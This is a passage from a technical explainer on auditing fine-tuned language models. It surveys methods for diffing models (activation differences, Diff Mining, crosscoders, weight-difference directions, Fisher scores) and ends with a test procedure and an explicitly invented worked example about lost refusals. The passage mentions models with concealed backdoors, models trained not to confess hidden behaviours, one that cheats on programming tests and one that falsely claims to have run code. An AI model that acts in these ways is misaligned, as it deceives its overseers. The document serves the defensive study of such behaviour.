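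| Also prompts that elicit a suspected behaviour | Compute the same scores on those prompts, the path integral of the behaviour's gradient, and the natural-gradient excess |
| Also the fine-tuning data | Rank training examples with influence functions, and use the training prompts as reference data |

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned open model often has both sets of weights but not the fine-tuning data. They can use Fisher scores computed on ordinary text to list the directions that changed the outputs on that text. But the list doesn't show which behaviour changed, and it can miss changes to behaviours that the text never elicits. They first need to find out what to look for, and other diffing methods are better suited to that.

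### Discovering a behaviour nobody suspected

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run both models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, then average the differences over the texts. They translate these averages into lists of related words. They also add them to the activations while the fine-tuned model writes, which exaggerates what it has learned. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, produced the word "Culinary".

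An AI agent then used these results to guess the training objectives of 33 fine-tuned models. With five queries per model, it identified the broad objective for 91% of them. An agent with 50 queries but no activation differences identified it for 39%. Both agents did worse on the details, where the first scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

Diff Mining, by Kocher and colleagues, needs only the models' output scores. It runs both models on 1,000 texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, records the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks tokens by how often it recorded them. On a replica of the model with 52 hidden biases, it found words related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" for a bias towards recipes containing chocolate. The choice of text affected the results here too. Spanish text brought up colour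 words, which matched a bias about Spanish answers, and mathematics problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

Another approach is to train a model to describe its own update. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a model, each trained to bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. They used 4,660 copies to train one LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model name its topic. For Qwen3-4B, answers from the other 100 copies averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. However, the adapter scored only 1.25 on models that had learned news stories instead. Another adapter, trained to report the secret codes, got none of 100 right for any of five base models.

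*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to a 70-billion-weight model and a wider range of training behaviours. The adapter works on much less familiar models, but it often reports behaviours from its training that the audited model doesn't have.

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text to break activations down into features. The crosscoder learns a shared set of features for both models but represents each feature separately in each model. They then find the features that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened, and have another language model describe them. After making three models forget hazardous knowledge, they used the descriptions to predict which other subjects the models had become worse at. Accuracy was between 92% and 98%, compared with 47% for random guesses.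 The results for emergent misalignment are less clear, because the paper gives an accuracy of 50% in one place and 68.2% in another.

Such elaborate methods may not be necessary. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that having a language model describe the differences between two models worked about as well as a method based on sparse features.

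All these methods can reveal a behaviour the auditor didn't suspect, but none identifies the weights responsible. Even a difference in one layer's activations may come from weights in any earlier layer.

### Reading the weight difference

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) analyse ΔW directly. They find that its top singular directions correspond to newly learned behaviours, and they detect the behaviours by checking whether the model's activations line up with these directions.

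*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates these directions into words and compares the results with activation differences and Diff Mining. It tests all the methods on the same versions of Qwen3.5-4B, which contain backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on). The best weight-based method placed a word naming the backdoor among its first ten words in 11 of 12 settings. Diff Mining did as well as any method on backdoors that the researchers had not tried to conceal, but no method withstood every attempt at concealment. Scoring a method this way requires knowing the right word in advance, so the results don't show how often a real auditor would succeed.

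The best method translates a direction into words by multiplying it by an average matrix of derivatives, which estimates the direction's effect on the final layer. The Fisher matrix for activations, G = JᵀHJ, uses the same kind of derivatives to calculate how many nats a direction contributes. The two can disagree because positive and negative effects can cancel in the average matrix. If a direction raises the score of "whale" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Its Fisher sensitivity is still nonzero because the Fisher matrix squares the effects before averaging. An auditor could use Fisher scores to select directions and average derivatives to describe them, but the comparison did not test this combination or any other use of Fisher scores.

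Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with ordinary answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one case, a method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in the control, because the control had also learned to read the trigger. A high Fisher score could mislead an auditor for the same reason.

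*From LoRA to Language* (2026) describes another source of false detections. It translated the directions of LoRA updates trained on a text-based game and found that, for every update, most of the game's command words ranked first for at least one direction in some layer. With so many directions, some will look relevant by chance. The same can happen in a Fisher analysis, which may produce billions of scores.

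If an auditor suspects a behaviour but can't elicit it, they can test for it by training the model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small random share of a model's weights on examples of the behaviour. Models that already have the tendency learn it more readily. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the LoRA weights brought this out at 64% of the level reached by training all of them. For two behaviours that the model isn't known to have, the figure was zero. Because the weights are chosen at random, the test doesn't show where in the model the behaviour is located.

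| Method | Can find an unsuspected behaviour? | Can suggest a location in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Yes | No |
| Diff Mining | Yes | No |
| Models trained to describe updates | Yes, within limits | No |
| Crosscoder features | Yes | No |
| Singular directions of ΔW | Yes | Yes, a layer and direction |
| Training a random share of weights | No | No |
| Fisher scores | Not by themselves | Yes, weights or directions |

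### Test models may be too easy to read

Minder and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, because each of their models had learned something narrow. They suspect that the readable traces are a form of overfitting. If all the training examples share a theme, a model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. In two of three models, removing the average activation difference made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data but better on ordinary text.

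The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Mixing in unrelated texts also made the false facts harder to learn, especially for a small Llama model, which may partly explain the weaker traces. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining outperformed activation differences on mixed data at every ratio they tried, up to two unrelated texts for each fine-tuning text.

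Narrow fine-tuning would probably make Fisher scores look better too. If an update changes the outputs on every text, almost any reference data will give the responsible directions high scores. The choice of reference data would matter much more for a model that learned many things that each appear only in certain contexts. Any test of a Fisher method should therefore include models trained on mixed data.

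*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigating the models succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which automatically generates varied openings for the model to continue. The tools used either outputs or activations, not weight differences or gradients. On the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their models, too, are narrow fine-tunes.

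Other researchers have since tried weight- or gradient-based methods on these models. Kane and colleagues' training test distinguished seven of them from their base model. With introspection adapters, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool, but that is lower than the 58.0% in the original comparison, so the adapters' lead may be small.

AuditBench also showed that useful evidence often fails to help an agent. In one case, the audited model cheated on programming tests. A tool found features in the model related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A list of directions with Fisher scores would be even harder to interpret. Such a list seems more useful once the auditor knows which behaviour to investigate.

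### How much storage and computation?

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each. The query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, and the key and value matrices are 1,024 by 4,096. Three feed-forward matrices connect 4,096 activations with 14,336 neurons. The number of weights per layer is

2 × 4,096² + 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 + 3 × 14,336 × 4,096 = 218.1 million

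or 6.98 billion in all 32 layers. The diagonal has one entry per weight, so at four bytes each it takes 28 gigabytes.

K-FAC stores an activation covariance for each distinct input and a gradient covariance for each matrix. The query, key and value matrices share one input, and two of the feed-forward matrices share another. For each layer, this gives

activations: 3 × 4,096² + 14,336² = 255.9 million

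gradients: 3 × 4,096² + 2 × 1,024² + 2 × 14,336² = 463.5 million

The covariance matrices have 719.3 million entries per layer and 23.0 billion across the model, which take up 92 gigabytes. EK-FAC needs their eigenvectors, which take up the same space, and a corrected eigenvalue for each direction, for a total of 120 gigabytes. An auditor who processes one layer at a time needs only about 4 gigabytes in memory. These figures leave out the embedding and output matrices, whose covariances over a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would be impractically large.

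The computation is modest. A forward and backward pass takes about six operations per weight for each token. The model has 8.03 billion weights, including the embedding and output matrices, so a million tokens take about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in two minutes. If each token counts as a separate example, computing the diagonal adds little time. Since (g_i a_j)² = g_i² a_j², the program can square the activations and gradients first and then multiply them as usual.

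For K-FAC, the passes take four operations per weight because they don't need the weight gradients, and accumulating the covariances takes two operations per entry. The total is about 7.8 × 10¹⁶ operations for a million tokens, or just over three minutes. The 20 million tokens used in the study of memorised text would take about 65 minutes. Finding the eigenvectors adds some time, and EK-FAC requires a second pass over the data.

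An auditor who only wants to compare whole matrices doesn't need Fisher scores. The model's layers contain 224 matrices. Grafting each one separately and measuring the exact KL divergence on 100,000 tokens requires only forward passes, which would take about 15 minutes on the same processor. Fisher scores are worth computing when there are too many candidates to graft one by one, such as the 7 billion directions inside those matrices.

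### A procedure for testing a location

The following procedure is a proposal that combines checks from the earlier sections. None of the studies described here tested it as a whole.

1. Define the behaviour and how to measure it. Decide in advance how many directions to select and what result would count against them.
2. Collect prompts on which the two models behave differently. Use some for scoring and keep the rest for testing.
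3. Measure the KL divergence between the models on the scoring prompts. Compare it with ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, calculated with each model's Fisher matrix.
4. Find the curvature basis of the base model. Estimate the sensitivity of each direction in both models, average the two values, and multiply by the squared coefficient of the update.
5. Repeat the scoring with fresh prompts and keep the directions that rank highly both times.
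6. Choose two comparison parts with the same squared size as the selected part. One consists of the directions with the largest coefficients, and the other of random directions.
7. Graft each part into the base model, and separately revert it in the fine-tuned model. Measure the behaviour on the test prompts, and check other abilities.
8. If the fine-tuning data are available, train a control model on the same prompts with ordinary answers, and repeat the scoring.

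Step 3 can use a linearised forward pass to get the approximate change in each logit, without a backward pass or a stored Fisher matrix. For one token, the predicted divergence is half the variance of these changes under the model's output probabilities, p, because the Fisher matrix of the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Step 4 uses EK-FAC because it can estimate sensitivities for any fixed set of directions. Running K-FAC separately on each model would produce two different sets of directions, which would make the scores hard to compare.

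The random part in step 6 needs the same squared size because a few thousand random directions out of 7 billion would contain almost none of the update, and any reasonable selection would beat them. The auditor could also rank by the path integral of the behaviour's gradient, which might well do better than the Fisher ranking because it distinguishes refusals from other outputs.

The auditor still needs step 7, because some entries will rank highest even if none of them causes anything. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares models using sparse features, found that in most settings only the highest-ranked feature caused the behaviour, and the other candidates had no systematic effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise warns that a fine-tuned model may not use a feature that seems unique to it. Scores alone are especially weak evidence when the update is a LoRA, since the Overlap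 Score had no clear relationship with harmfulness in that case.

The result of step 7 also depends on the behaviour measured. *From LoRA to Language* kept only parts of an update that had taught a model to play the game and follow a certain rule. With only the feed-forward part, the model won 92% of 60 games and followed the rule 92% of the time. It won 77% with only the attention part, but followed the rule 7% of the time. An auditor who counted only wins would have missed how much the model's rule-following depended on the feed-forward part.

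### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on customer-service conversations, and its refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 92% to 40%. The auditor has 1,000 such requests and uses half for scoring and half for testing.

On the scoring requests, the measured KL divergence from the base to the fine-tuned model is 0.030 nats per token. The quadratic estimate is 0.026 with the base model's Fisher matrix and 0.035 with the fine-tuned model's. Both estimates are within a factor of two of the measured value, which was the auditor's condition for continuing. If either had been 0.3, the auditor would have used the path integral instead of the Fisher ranking.

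An average over all tokens can hide larger errors at the tokens that matter most. For example, if whether the model refuses depends on a single token, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusing there from 92% to 40%, the exact divergence at that token is 0.61 nats. The base estimate is 0.30 nats and the fine-tuned estimate is 0.97. Errors of this size are tolerable in a shortlist that the auditor will test, but not in a calculation of how much each part of the model contributed to the change.

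The auditor selects the 100,000 highest-scoring directions. They account for 60% of the total score but only 2% of the update's squared size. Most rank highly again on fresh prompts. The parts of the update used for comparison also contain 2% of its squared size. The table shows refusal rates on the test requests for two possible outcomes.

| Part of the update | Outcome 1: grafted | Outcome 1: reverted | Outcome 2: grafted | Outcome 2: reverted |
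|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 40% | 92% | 40% |
| Highest Fisher scores | 52% | 81% | 88% | 44% |
| Largest coefficients | 78% | 55% | 78% | 55% |
| Random, average of 20 | 89% | 43% | 89% | 43% |
| All | 40% | 92% | 40% | 92% |

With 500 requests, each rate has a margin of error of about four points. In outcome 1, grafting the selected directions produces 40 of the 52 points of lost refusals, and reverting them restores 41. The largest coefficients account for about 15 points and random directions for 3. These results support the proposed location of the change, provided the reverted model still answers harmless requests sensibly, since a model that refuses everything would also score well on this test.

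In outcome 2, the auditor should reject the location. The selected directions account for only 4 points, about the same as random ones, even though the divergence check succeeded and the ranking was stable. Suppose grafting them still causes a divergence of 0.018 nats per token, more than half of the total. The Fisher scores would then have correctly identified directions that changed the outputs, but the change could be mostly in how the model words its refusals. The auditor could try a longer shortlist, but would need to test it on new requests to avoid choosing a shortlist that succeeded by luck.

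Third, random directions may do nearly as well as the selected ones, with both restoring most of the refusals. The behaviour would then be spread too widely through the update to be located in any small part of it.

### What the auditor could then claim

From outcome 1, auditors could conclude that, on requests like those tested, the selected part of the update is enough to cause about three-quarters of the lost refusals, and that removing it from this model restores about as many. Developers could also consider removing it as a repair, if the model keeps its other abilities.

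High Fisher scores in some directions would not justify saying that the behaviour exists only in those directions, or that freezing them would prevent the behaviour in another training run. A control model could show whether ordinary training on the same prompts produces the same ranking, but not why the developer chose the data. A search based on harmful requests cannot rule out a backdoor with a different trigger.

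The procedure also can't show that nothing else changed. Suppose an auditor wanted to guarantee that no kind of response had become more than one percentage point more or less common. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of at most 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 nats over a whole response would be enough. For responses of 200 tokens, that is a millionth of a nat per token, 30,000 times less than the divergence in the example. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the kinds of prompts the auditor measured.

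Such a claim is much easier to refute. If the developer says that fine-tuning affected only refusals, but the two models differ by 0.02 nats per token on questions about cooking, something else has changed. The auditor can use Diff Mining or a similar method to find out what changed, and then apply the procedure to that behaviour.
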